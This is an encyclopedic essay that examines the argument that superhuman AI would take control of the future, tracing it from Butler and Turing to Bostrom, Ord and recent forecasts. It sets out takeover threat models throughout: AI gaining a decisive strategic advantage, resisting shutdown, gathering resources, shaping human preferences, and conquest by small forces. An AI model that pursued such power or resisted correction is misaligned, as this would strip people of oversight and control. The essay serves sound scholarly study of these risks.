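# Would AI more capable than all humans determine the future?

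## The argument and its origins

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that if machines become more capable than all humans, control over the future will pass from people to machines. They consider this transfer of power more important than any other effect advanced AI might have, including job losses and cures for diseases. The English writer Samuel Butler published a version of this argument in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and the mathematician Alan Turing took it up in 1951. Since about 2014, it has been one of the main reasons researchers give for considering AI a threat to civilisation as a whole.

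Superhuman AI here means AI that outperforms every human, and humans working together, at the abilities people use to steer events, such as planning, research, persuasion and organisation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because playing chess is not one of these abilities. A system that outperforms any single scientist but not a research institute does not qualify either, since people mostly steer events through firms, states and other organisations. An AI system is aligned when it has the goals and values its makers intend. A superhuman system could be badly misaligned, and much of the debate is about whether good alignment would change who ends up in charge.

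### The steps of the argument

Writers have put the argument in many forms, most of them loose. In full it has five premises and two conclusions:

- Premise 1 (capability): AI will exceed all humans, singly and together, in the abilities people use to steer events.
- Premise 2 (power): The party more capable in these abilities comes to hold most of the power to steer events.
- Premise 3 (control): Less capable humans cannot lastingly direct how the more capable party uses that power.
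- Conclusion A: AI would determine the future.
- Premise 4 (permanence): The new arrangement would be very hard to reverse.
- Premise 5 (priority): What becomes of people and the long-run future depends more on this transfer of power than on AI's other effects.
- Conclusion B: The transfer of power is the central concern about advanced AI.

Conclusion A depends on Premise 3, which is easy to overlook. Heads of government know less about medicine than their surgeons and less about war than their generals, yet they direct both. Someone could therefore accept that superhuman AI would hold most of the power to steer events but deny that it would determine the future, if "determine" means, roughly, that the course of civilisation depends on the AI's goals.

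Conclusion A is also conditional, so someone can accept that superhuman AI would determine the future while doubting that anyone will build it. That doubt weakens Conclusion B, because a transfer of power to superhuman AI is hardly the central concern today if such AI is centuries away or impossible. Some people accept the conditional and conclude that we should make sure Premise 1 never comes true.

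The steps need spelling out because the short version of the argument does not work. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-run effects of AI, assessed several versions in 2023. *Will malign AI agents control the future?* rates the claim that people will "lose control" to faster and more competent machines as suggestive but not valid as stated. As a counterexample, it notes that people own software far superior to themselves and do not seem to lose power by owning it. This does not apply to Premise 1 as worded above, since a spreadsheet is superior at arithmetic but has no skill in persuasion or organisation. It does challenge Premise 3, because if very good tools have so far stayed tools, a defender of the argument has to explain at what point, and why, they would stop being tools.

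### From Butler to Ord

In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler applied its theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch *Press* signed "Cellarius". He wrote that machines descend from the lever much as animals descend from simpler animals, but that they change far faster and human choice takes the place of natural selection. He concluded that people were making their own successors and would one day be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

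Butler's letter is half a joke, but it does propose a mechanism. Machines gain power over people because every year more people spend their working lives tending them, whereas most people now expect machines to do so by outwitting us. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is an early case for Premise 4 (permanence), and it rests on dependence alone. Butler thought machines would treat people kindly, as farmers treat their stock, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, but he recognised that this would last only until machines could reproduce without help. He gave little beyond extrapolation to support his claim that machines would come to surpass people and hold supremacy, and declared that no "truly philosophic mind" could question it.

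He worked the letter into a satirical novel, *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed most of their machinery after reading a treatise on the danger. To the objection that machines are simple and mindless, the treatise replies that their lack of consciousness now is no guarantee that they will lack it later. A rival writer in the novel regards machines as extra limbs, which make their owner stronger and take nothing from him. Much of today's disagreement about Premise 3 is still between these two views.

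Turing cited *Erewhon* by name in his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", which asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and consider the consequences. Most later versions of the argument have kept this conditional form. Butler had treated machines mainly as a species, but Turing also gave reasons based on their ability to think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Premise 2 depends entirely on this inference, because Turing did not describe how better thinking would lead to control. In another broadcast that year he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a safeguard, but he moved quickly to how humbled humans would feel as a species even if it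 worked. Scholars still disagree about how much of this he meant seriously.

The first real argument for Premise 1 came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought this would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. But the improvements might level off if each one takes much more effort than the last. His definition also compares the machine with individual people, not with thousands of people working together.

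Good did not address Premise 2, and he stated Premise 3 as a condition. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not say how likely it was to be docile. Butler had favored destroying machines, but Good thought human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

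Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, filled in much of what Good had skipped. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about how capability might become power and why people might fail to control the result. A system that improved itself quickly could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. He argued that almost any final goal would give such a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so people shouldn't assume that a highly intelligent machine would be kind. Its dominance could be permanent, because a single power without rivals could keep its position indefinitely. Bostrom's best-known analogy compares our future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends mostly on people. His case did not depend on a particular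 date for superintelligence. But he focused mostly on a single system that pulls ahead of everyone, with one chapter on a world of many competing systems, so the book explains much less about how capability would lead to power if progress were slow and widely shared.

Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, gave a compact modern statement of the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), an extract from which Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). He wrote that humanity controls its own fate, while chimpanzees and blackbirds do not, because of our unique mental abilities. An AI that surpassed those abilities in almost every domain would replace us as the most intelligent entity on Earth. Ord conceded, as looser versions of the argument do not, that this might not be much cause for concern on its own, since there are many ways people might hope to keep control.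 He worried because the few researchers working on those ways were finding them far harder than they had anticipated. Premise 3 in Ord's version therefore depends on how hard alignment and control turn out to be, and real progress on them would weaken the conclusion.

Ord also sketched how a system with only an internet connection might gather computers, money and human helpers. This is a fair answer to people who think software cannot act in the world, but it shows only that a seizure of power is possible, and Premise 2 is a much stronger claim. He called the case for existential risk from AI speculative, but argued that it deserves priority because a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a very small one, such as the risk from asteroids. This compares one danger with another, whereas Premise 5 depends on comparing the transfer of power with everything else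 AI will do to people's lives, which Ord does not do in the extract.

Bostrom and Ord both put misaligned goals near the centre of the argument, but some more recent writers give them less weight. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argued that many of the dangers would remain even if developers solved alignment. Superhuman AI might treat us well or badly, he wrote, "but the future would belong to it, not us". This is Conclusion A in its purest form. His main reason is that nobody can control something they can neither understand nor predict, which is not enough by itself. The owner of a chess engine cannot predict its moves but can still start and stop it. Aguirre also needs the claim, which he makes, that superhuman AI would differ from the engine in having goals and agency of its own. He is among those who accept the conditional and treat it as a reason to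 act. He wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI, and developers to build powerful tools instead of autonomous general systems. Humanity as a whole would then decide deliberately whether to grant AI authority later, a step that writers openly disagreed about by 2026.

### How near superhuman AI looks

Good's feedback loop is one reason to think AI will not stop at the human level. *The Problem* (2024) gives others from engineering. It is a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. And AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch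 and surpassed every human player in three days. That example is weaker evidence about the abilities that matter here, such as persuasion and organisation, because they lack Go's fixed rules and clear winner. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit for machines were exactly the human level.

Forecasters disagree widely about when such AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its estimates much earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it without any human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks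 before 2028. That is close to Premise 1, but it compares AI with individual experts, not with the organisations they work in.

The main evidence behind this change is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. An error that large is a good reason to revise the forecast, but also a reason to be cautious about the revised one, especially as METR would not be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

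A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on earlier predictions) in 2047. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a lower threshold than superhuman AI, so the panel expects a weaker system around two decades later than the AI Futures Project expects a stronger one. Some of the gap arises because the question asks when panelists will agree that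 the system exists, which may come years after it does, but this probably does not explain all twenty years.

Recent evidence supports the earlier dates. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found the same pattern more widely (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Eighteen months of errors in one direction cannot settle what happens by 2050, and none of these forecasts compares AI with whole institutions. But Premise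 1 is worth taking seriously even if the early dates are wrong. Multiplying the expert panel's figures gives about a 40 percent chance that the premise's weaker threshold will be passed by 2050, and about a 60 percent chance by 2065.

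## What it means to determine the future

Conclusion A is that superhuman AI would determine the future, and the premises supporting it rely on the terms "power" and "control". People use all three terms loosely. An asteroid could determine the future without wanting anything, and a regulator can control an industry it doesn't know how to run. Some of the argument's appeal comes from using these terms in more than one sense, so it helps to define them before testing the premises.

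### Power-to and power-over

Power-to is an agent's capacity to bring about a broad range of outcomes, such as building railways or stopping an epidemic. Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Both differ from capability, which is what an agent can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. For example, a brilliant engineer who is imprisoned loses most of her power-to, even though she is still as capable as before.

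The best-known account of power-over is in the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but this doesn't show that he has power over them, because they would have driven on the right anyway. A policeman who directs traffic off its usual route does have such power. Dahl measured power as the chance that someone does something if you act, minus the chance that they do it if you don't. If a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a book, and a 99 percent chance once his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over whether he reads it is 0.98. If the threat makes no difference, the professor's power is zero.

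Dahl also warned that amounts of power are hard to add up. He could get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary, because there is no common scale for how many people someone influences, in what respect and how strongly. This is a problem for Premise 2, that the more capable party gets "most of the power to steer events". Its defenders can avoid the problem by naming the events they care about, such as wars, laws and the building of new AI, and arguing about each.

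Dahl identified power by its effects, while later writers such as Peter Morriss treat it as a capacity, which its holder may never use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), theorists also disagree about whether power-over is one kind of power-to, namely the capacity to impose one's will, or something different. The argument about AI needs both power-over and power-to, but it doesn't depend on settling how they are related. The philosopher Amy Allen similarly found in *Rethinking Power* (1998) that existing feminist accounts stressed either domination or empowerment and missed what the other explained.

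Power over someone is not always objectionable, since parents and teachers have it. Domination is being subject to someone else's illegitimate power over you. The philosopher Philip Pettit made prominent the view that you can be dominated even if that power is never used. A slave with a gentle master is still dominated, because the master could choose to mistreat him. Philosophers disagree about what makes power over others illegitimate, but one plausible sign is that its holder could use it against people's interests without having to answer to them.

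### Three ways of losing power

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, distinguished domination from two other forms of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. An AI that seized everything would probably cause all three, but each can occur without the others.

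Suppose an AI system could coerce anyone on Earth and answered to nobody, but never used this power. People would go on running their lives and governments as before. On Pettit's view, the AI would still dominate them, though Bales accepts that some readers will deny that unused power disempowers anyone.

Suppose automated companies buy up so much land and energy that most people cannot afford a decent life, and human governments could stop this but choose not to. This is incapacitation alone, because the companies give nobody orders and the course of civilisation still depends on human decisions. Bales points out that many systems, each taking a little, could together strip people of what they need, as locusts do.

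In Bales's example of disenfranchisement, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and flourishes there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which people have no say. In one version, people also have weapons so destructive that the AI systems would lose more than they gained by interfering with Earth, so it is hard to say that they dominate people. Bales leaves it partly open whether this should count as disempowerment, since people would still have a flourishing civilisation of their own.

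Conclusion A is about disenfranchisement, so evidence that AI would treat people well is not evidence against it, although such evidence affects how much anyone should mind being disenfranchised. Under Bales's definition, humanity keeps its influence as long as some human process shapes civilisation, and the whims of a single dictator count as a human process. Humanity would therefore not be disenfranchised if one person ruled everyone else through obedient AI, even though nearly everyone would have lost their say.

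### Why AI's gain need not be people's loss

The simplest version of the argument is that AI will gain power, so people will lose it. Bales showed that this uses "power" in two senses, power-to (the ability to do things) and domination (power over others). Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, which is a reason to think AI will seek power-to. But AI's gain implies people's loss only if the power is domination, which always has a victim. Power-to can grow for everyone at once. When a researcher cures a cancer and gets rich, both she and her patients can do more than before.

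Bales thinks AI systems with power-to might use it to gain power over people, either because human labour is useful to them or because people might switch them off. He thinks this route works best if AI is strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that it has no use for them, and if force would get it more than trade would. AI systems could also do great harm without wanting to command anyone, by taking resources people need or changing the environment they live in.

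How bad this gets depends heavily on what Bales calls the scope of an AI's goals. A trading system that must advise on one trade within the next minute has little use for a country's farmland, whereas one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more resources. Bales ends with ten claims that a strong case for disempowerment draws on, including that some AI systems will have broad goals and that people will voluntarily give such systems substantial power. Not all ten have to be true, but he considers the existing arguments for them speculative.

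Bales's objection defeats the simple argument but does less damage to Premise 2, which is about shares. If a woman's income doubles while everyone else's grows tenfold, she can buy more bread than before, but others will outbid her for a house by the sea. Civilisation can take only one course, so people and AI compete over it in the same way wherever they want incompatible things. Where their wishes are compatible, both can have what they want, and his objection applies fully.

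### A test for control

Control over the future is the degree to which the course of civilisation depends on what a given party wants. This suggests a test in the spirit of Dahl's measure. Hold the AI's aims fixed, imagine that people want something different, and ask whether the outcome changes. Then hold human wishes fixed, give the AI different aims, and ask again. Take a single question, whether civilisation settles other planets:

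| | AI aims to settle them | AI aims to leave them alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People want to settle them** | Settled | Settled if people have control, left alone if the AI has |
| **People want to leave them alone** | Left alone if people have control, settled if the AI has | Left alone |

When people and an AI want the same thing, the outcome is the same whoever is in control, so only a disagreement can show which of them determines the future. As long as the AI wants what people want, they can't learn from experience whether they could overrule it.

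People and AI systems can also share control, or neither can have it. If civilisation settles the planets only when both want to, each has a veto and so has some control. If it settles them whatever anyone wants, perhaps because rival groups are racing for territory, then neither is in control.

The political theorist Brian Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and measured power by how much opposition an actor can overcome (Lukes and Haglund 2005, *Power and Luck*). If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. People living under a kind AI that they could not overrule would be lucky in the same way.

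Lukes and Haglund think that theorists who use this distinction attribute too much to luck. They argue that chance alone can't plausibly explain outcomes that regularly suit a group. For example, business owners may never need to lobby against a policy, because politicians' chances at the next election already depend on how businesses behave. Something similar could be true of people and AI. If developers chose an AI's aims and retrain it whenever people dislike the results, the match between its aims and human wishes is not due to chance alone.

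The test misses this kind of control if it holds the AI's aims fixed, so the timing of human influence also matters. People have control only once if their wishes make a difference only while developers are building the system, as with a constitution that nobody can amend, but they keep control if their wishes continue to make a difference afterward.

An obedient AI shows why it is worth running the test in both directions. Suppose the AI's only aim is to do what people ask. If people change their minds, the outcome changes, so they are in control. But if the AI's aims changed, the outcome would change too, and people might be unable to prevent it. In that case, they would be in control only as long as the AI stayed obedient. Much of the disagreement about Premise 3 is about how secure that control would be.

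### Hard cases

Bales borrows Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. If the coach's ideas about tactics change, the team plays differently, so the coach controls the tactics. The players still control the larger purpose, because they could find another coach if they decided they would rather have a relaxed game on Sundays.

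A constitutional monarch is in nearly the opposite position. The monarch signs every law, but the ministers would have produced the same laws even if the monarch had hated them. Dahl described a company president whose officials obey every new policy at once. An investigator then finds that the head of sales proposed each policy beforehand. People could similarly end up approving everything AI proposes without affecting what happens.

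When a regent governs for a child ruler, the child's wishes have no effect, even if the regent does everything for the child's good, because serving someone's interests is different from being under their control. But a regency is meant to end, so who determines the future depends on which years one asks about. If the law transfers power when the ruler turns eighteen, the later reign will depend on what the ruler wants, but if the regent decides when the ruler is ready, the transfer may never happen.

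An investor may know nothing about shares and leave every purchase to a fund manager, but if she decides to retire early or avoid tobacco companies, her portfolio changes. This is good evidence that a less capable party can stay in control. She keeps control partly because she can read her statement and move her money, and partly because auditors, courts and rival managers are as capable as the manager she hired. Anyone who applies the comparison to a superhuman AI needs to explain what would fill the role of those auditors, courts and rivals.

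When a chess player copies an engine, the moves depend on the engine and not on what she thinks of the position, even though her hand moves every piece. Copying also caused a problem for Dahl and two colleagues when they used voting records to rank American senators by influence. A senator who always followed the most powerful member would have ranked just as high while influencing nobody. The chess player still has some control, because she could stop copying whenever she liked. But she could then no longer beat strong opponents, so her freedom to stop is of little use if she badly needs to win.

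The hardest case is an AI that shapes what people want. Steven Lukes has argued that power can work by influencing people's beliefs and preferences so that they never object. Suppose people get everything they ask for, but an AI has led them to ask for it. Changing their wishes would still change the outcome, so a test that changes only their wishes would wrongly suggest that people are in control. The test has to give the AI different aims and let human wishes change in response. If people then ask for something else and get it, the original outcome depended on the AI.

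Weak versions of AI shaping what people want already exist. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes a 2023 field experiment on roughly 5,000 users of X. Switching on the site's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. This influence is much weaker than an AI deciding what humanity wants, and parents, teachers and advertisers shape people's wishes too. One could ask whether people would still endorse their wishes if they knew where those wishes came from, but a persuasive enough AI could shape their answer as well.

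### Events, decisions and ends

The investor and the chess player keep control of some things and give up others, so it matters what AI would take over. Conclusion A requires that AI set the goals that decisions serve. Causing most events would not be enough, since engines already do most of the world's heavy lifting for purposes that people choose. Making most decisions would not be enough either, since a thermostat makes every decision about when to heat an office, but someone else chooses the temperature.

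In practice, making decisions is hard to separate from setting ends. Chin and colleagues describe organisations that take strategic plans from AI tools, which their makers typically tune to measurable short-term figures such as revenue growth and market share. If managers adopt the recommended goals without checking them against what they value, the organisation's stated objectives can drift from its values without any single decision being clearly wrong. An AI that makes most of the decisions may therefore come to set many of the ends, even if nobody intended it to.

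### Keeping control without controlling AI

Chin and colleagues start from what people care about and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that are a foregone conclusion, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling it. Other definitions of AI "loss of control" usually refer to people failing to constrain an AI system. On Chin and colleagues' view, what matters is whether people can keep getting food, shelter and company and deciding what to do next, which they might manage without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

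They think control in this sense requires four things. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with whatever disrupts their plans. The goals of the parts must also fit those of the whole. A delivery company, for example, needs its drivers to want to arrive on time. The cycle worked for humanity as a whole in the case of the ozone layer. People noticed the thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and put the ban into effect, and the layer has gradually been recovering.

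Since any of the four can fail, people can lose control without AI gaining it. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Klarna had become less able to satisfy customers, but the assistant had not gained any power over the company.

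This approach usefully corrects the habit of looking only at the AI, and it gives people something to work on even if some AI systems turn out to be hard to constrain. It does much less to answer Premise 3. Chin and colleagues concede that if AI could completely undermine human oversight, no amount of control over our own systems would preserve our ability to achieve goals, and most defenders of the argument are worried about that case. The approach also works best for goals that people can pursue without getting in AI's way. In Bales's galaxy example, people on Earth would have plenty of control by this definition but still wouldn't determine the course of civilisation.

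### What "dominated by AI" covers

Even a precise definition of control does not settle what counts as AI. Magnus Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* points out that such a future could take very different forms. The AI might be advanced machine-learning software, or it might be brain emulations (often called uploads), which are working copies of human brains run on computers. It might also be people who had gradually added so many implants and genetic changes that we would now call most of their intelligence artificial.

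"Dominated" covers just as wide a range of situations. AI could hold most of the power in a democratically elected government, or it could have power limited only by physics, far more than even the government of North Korea has. Arrangements could also differ from place to place, especially if civilisation spread so far through space that its parts lost contact.

Vinding was mostly objecting to people who start from the premise that AI will dominate the future and go straight to preparing for a sudden leap by a single system. But his examples also raise a problem for the dependence test, which treats people and AI as separate parties with separate wishes. If the AI is a copy of someone's grandmother, it is not obvious whether her wishes count as human or AI wishes. Two people could agree on everything such copies would do and still disagree about whether humanity had lost control, because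 only one of them counts the copies as human. With gradual enhancement, there might be no date on which one party took over from the other.

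## The comparison with other species

The best-known support for Premise 2, that the more capable party comes to hold most of the power to steer events, is the comparison between humans and other animals, such as Bostrom's with gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide about logging, farming and hunting. Royte (2017) reported in *The Gorillas Dian Fossey Saved Are Facing New Challenges* that the mountain gorillas Fossey studied in Rwanda were growing in number, largely because people had decided to protect them, although pressure on them was rising. What the gorillas wanted did not affect any of these decisions. Many writers expect that a machine "species" more capable than ours would have the same power over us.

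### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes his definition, which is the problem of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. The argument behind it has two premises and a conclusion:

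- Humans control what happens to gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
- Machines may become substantially more intelligent than humans.
- So humans may lose control over what happens to them.

Russell presented this as a problem to solve, so the conclusion is only that people may lose control. Most of the dispute is about the word "because" in the first premise. Russell is firm that intelligence is the cause, and called it the most important single factor in controlling the planet, according to TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, a summary of a December 2025 podcast interview. Nick Bostrom suggested how intelligence gives control in a 2015 talk that AI Impacts also quotes. He asked why chimpanzees had never flicked humanity's off switch, for instance by choking us, and answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them. He said a superintelligent machine would do this much better.

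The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave a fuller version, which he called the "second species" argument. In *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo 2020), it has four steps:

- People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals.
- By default, those goals will be misaligned with what people want.
- Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

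Ngo was most confident that people will build such AIs, and next most confident that misaligned agents would then gain control. He was least confident that the AIs would have large, long-term goals. He took that question seriously because humans owed their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence, and a machine without a similar drive might not seek power. His argument is therefore narrower than Premise 2, which is meant to hold whatever the more capable party wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the second species argument as a two-sentence introduction to AI risk, but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

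### Intelligence and dominance among animals

Cleverer species don't generally dominate less clever ones, which weakens the comparison. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense. Humans have also tried for thousands of years to get rid of rats, without success.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) lists species that have done well without general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria have lasted for billions. Part of the explanation is that intelligence takes a lot of energy, which is wasted in a habitat that hardly changes. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest.

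Klotz measures success by how long a lineage lasts, but a species can last without having power. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years, yet they can't stop people from catching them for bait and bleeding them to test medicines. Klotz accepts that humans are the dominant species. Even on survival the evidence is mixed, since *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that mammals with larger brains were less likely to die out than others of similar size.

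Defenders of the comparison can also reply that elephants and moths hardly compete for anything, and that elephants do no research and don't organise in groups larger than a herd. Premise 2 is about abilities such as research and large-scale organisation, which only humans have to any great degree. This reply works, but it also means that the animal kingdom provides just one case in favour of the premise.

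### Brains or culture

Human dominance over other species may not come from individual brainpower. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016), a review of a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, reports that trained chimpanzees are often better than people at remembering the order of ten digits shown briefly on a screen. Collins would dispute that chimpanzees match us in raw brainpower, but the result counts against the view that people have more of every mental ability.

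Henrich attributes human success to "collective brains", the ability of groups to pool knowledge and learn from one another over generations. Clever people without the right cultural knowledge often die. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, gives the example of Sir John Franklin, who died in the Arctic with 128 officers and crew after ice trapped their ships, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. Individual reasoning can even do harm. Bitter manioc contains cyanide, which people remove by leaching and toasting the manioc at length. A clever cook might stop once the bitterness had gone, but *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that amounts too small to taste can still cause serious harm over the years.

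Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, used the cultural account to argue against the comparison with AI. He argued that two things separate modern humans from chimpanzees: symbolic language, in which people can develop theories, and technology that each generation improves. Humans went from having neither to having both, and that change cannot happen again. A machine could improve on our physics, but this would be a smaller change than going from no physics to ours. Humans also made these advances late in their history. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and 70,000 years ago the world had perhaps a few hundred thousand people. They presumably had much the same potential as we do, but they did not determine the fate of gorillas.

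The timing is good evidence that brains are not the whole explanation, but they are a large part of it, because a chimpanzee raised among people does not learn physics. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple learning programs build virtual artefacts. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and they did best when they were large and only partly connected. But human reasoning was also important to the innovations. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) similarly suggests that social learning takes hold only when individuals are capable enough to give one another reliable cues.

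AI could probably have the same advantage on either account, which is what matters for Premise 2. If humans came to dominate because of better brains, a better artificial brain might do the same. If they did so by pooling knowledge, AI can pool knowledge too. Language models learn from a large share of what people have written, so they start with much of human culture, and copies of a system can share what each of them learns. The cultural account therefore gives little reason to think that AI couldn't outdo people. But it does imply that AI would have to outdo humanity as a whole, with its libraries, laboratories and governments, rather than a single human brain. The definition of superhuman AI used here already requires this.

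Vinding also argued that future AI would not be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees, because physics, economics and game theory would apply to it as well. He is probably right, but understanding something in general terms is often not enough to control it. In chess, his own example, a beginner has a rating of around 300, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest any person has achieved. Estimates put perfect play at around 3600. Vinding concluded that the best human is much closer to the best possible player than to a beginner. But by his figures, a gap of 700 points leaves the weaker player winning about 1.5 percent of the time, so Carlsen would lose nearly every game to a perfect player despite understanding chess very well.

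### Designers and beekeepers

The biggest difference between the two cases is that AI developers can choose how to train a system, test it, and abandon versions they dislike, whereas gorillas had no say in what our ancestors would want. This difference matters less if developers turn out to be bad at controlling an AI's goals.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer wrote imaginary memoirs by humans who had been aligned with ants, one of whom builds a bridge for his colony and risks his life to spear an anteater. He concluded that no way of aligning humans with ants seems completely satisfactory, even from the ants' point of view. People have a better chance with AI, because ants are an unusually hard case: they can't explain what they want or complain when they don't get it. This difference counts against Premise 3, that people could not lastingly direct how AI used its power. It doesn't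 affect Premise 2, because even a perfectly designed AI could still hold most of the power.

Bees are a more cheerful comparison than gorillas. Beekeepers house their colonies, feed them through bad winters and treat them for mites. They also decide where the hive stands and how much honey to take, so the bees live well without being in charge. Butler recognised that such kindness may last only as long as it is useful. People looked after horses for their work too, and the number of horses fell sharply once tractors and lorries could do it instead. People also care for cats and dogs out of affection, even when the animals aren't useful, but owners still decide whether they breed.

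These objections leave a more modest argument than the slogan about gorillas. If superhuman AI has aims that conflict with ours and the drive to pursue them, its aims will tend to prevail unless its makers can direct it. The history of humans and gorillas supports this claim, but we can't infer from it whether AI would have such aims or whether its makers could direct it.

### Conquest by small forces

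Conflicts between human societies are in some ways a closer comparison. Both sides already had language and technology, so whatever allowed one to conquer the other was not one of Vinding's unrepeatable steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the "AI 2027" scenario, examined three such conquests in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), two led by the Spaniards Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro and one by the Portuguese Afonso de Albuquerque.

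| | Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | Afonso, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European force** | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons on landing | 168 soldiers | Usually about 1,000 soldiers |
| **Opponents** | Aztec empire of several million people | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | Several richer states, some with more cannons |
| **Local allies** | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final assault | Some Inca generals, and puppet rulers | Local forces in many battles |
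| **Disease** | Smallpox before the final assault | A devastating plague, during a civil war | No part |

Kokotajlo argued that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. People sometimes defend the opposite view by pointing out that China is far more capable than any individual but can't conquer the world. The conquistadors, however, succeeded with much less than overwhelming strength. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have taken Mexico. He guessed that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of conquest and their opponents did not. Pizarro, for example, seized the Inca emperor much as Cortés had seized the Aztec one.

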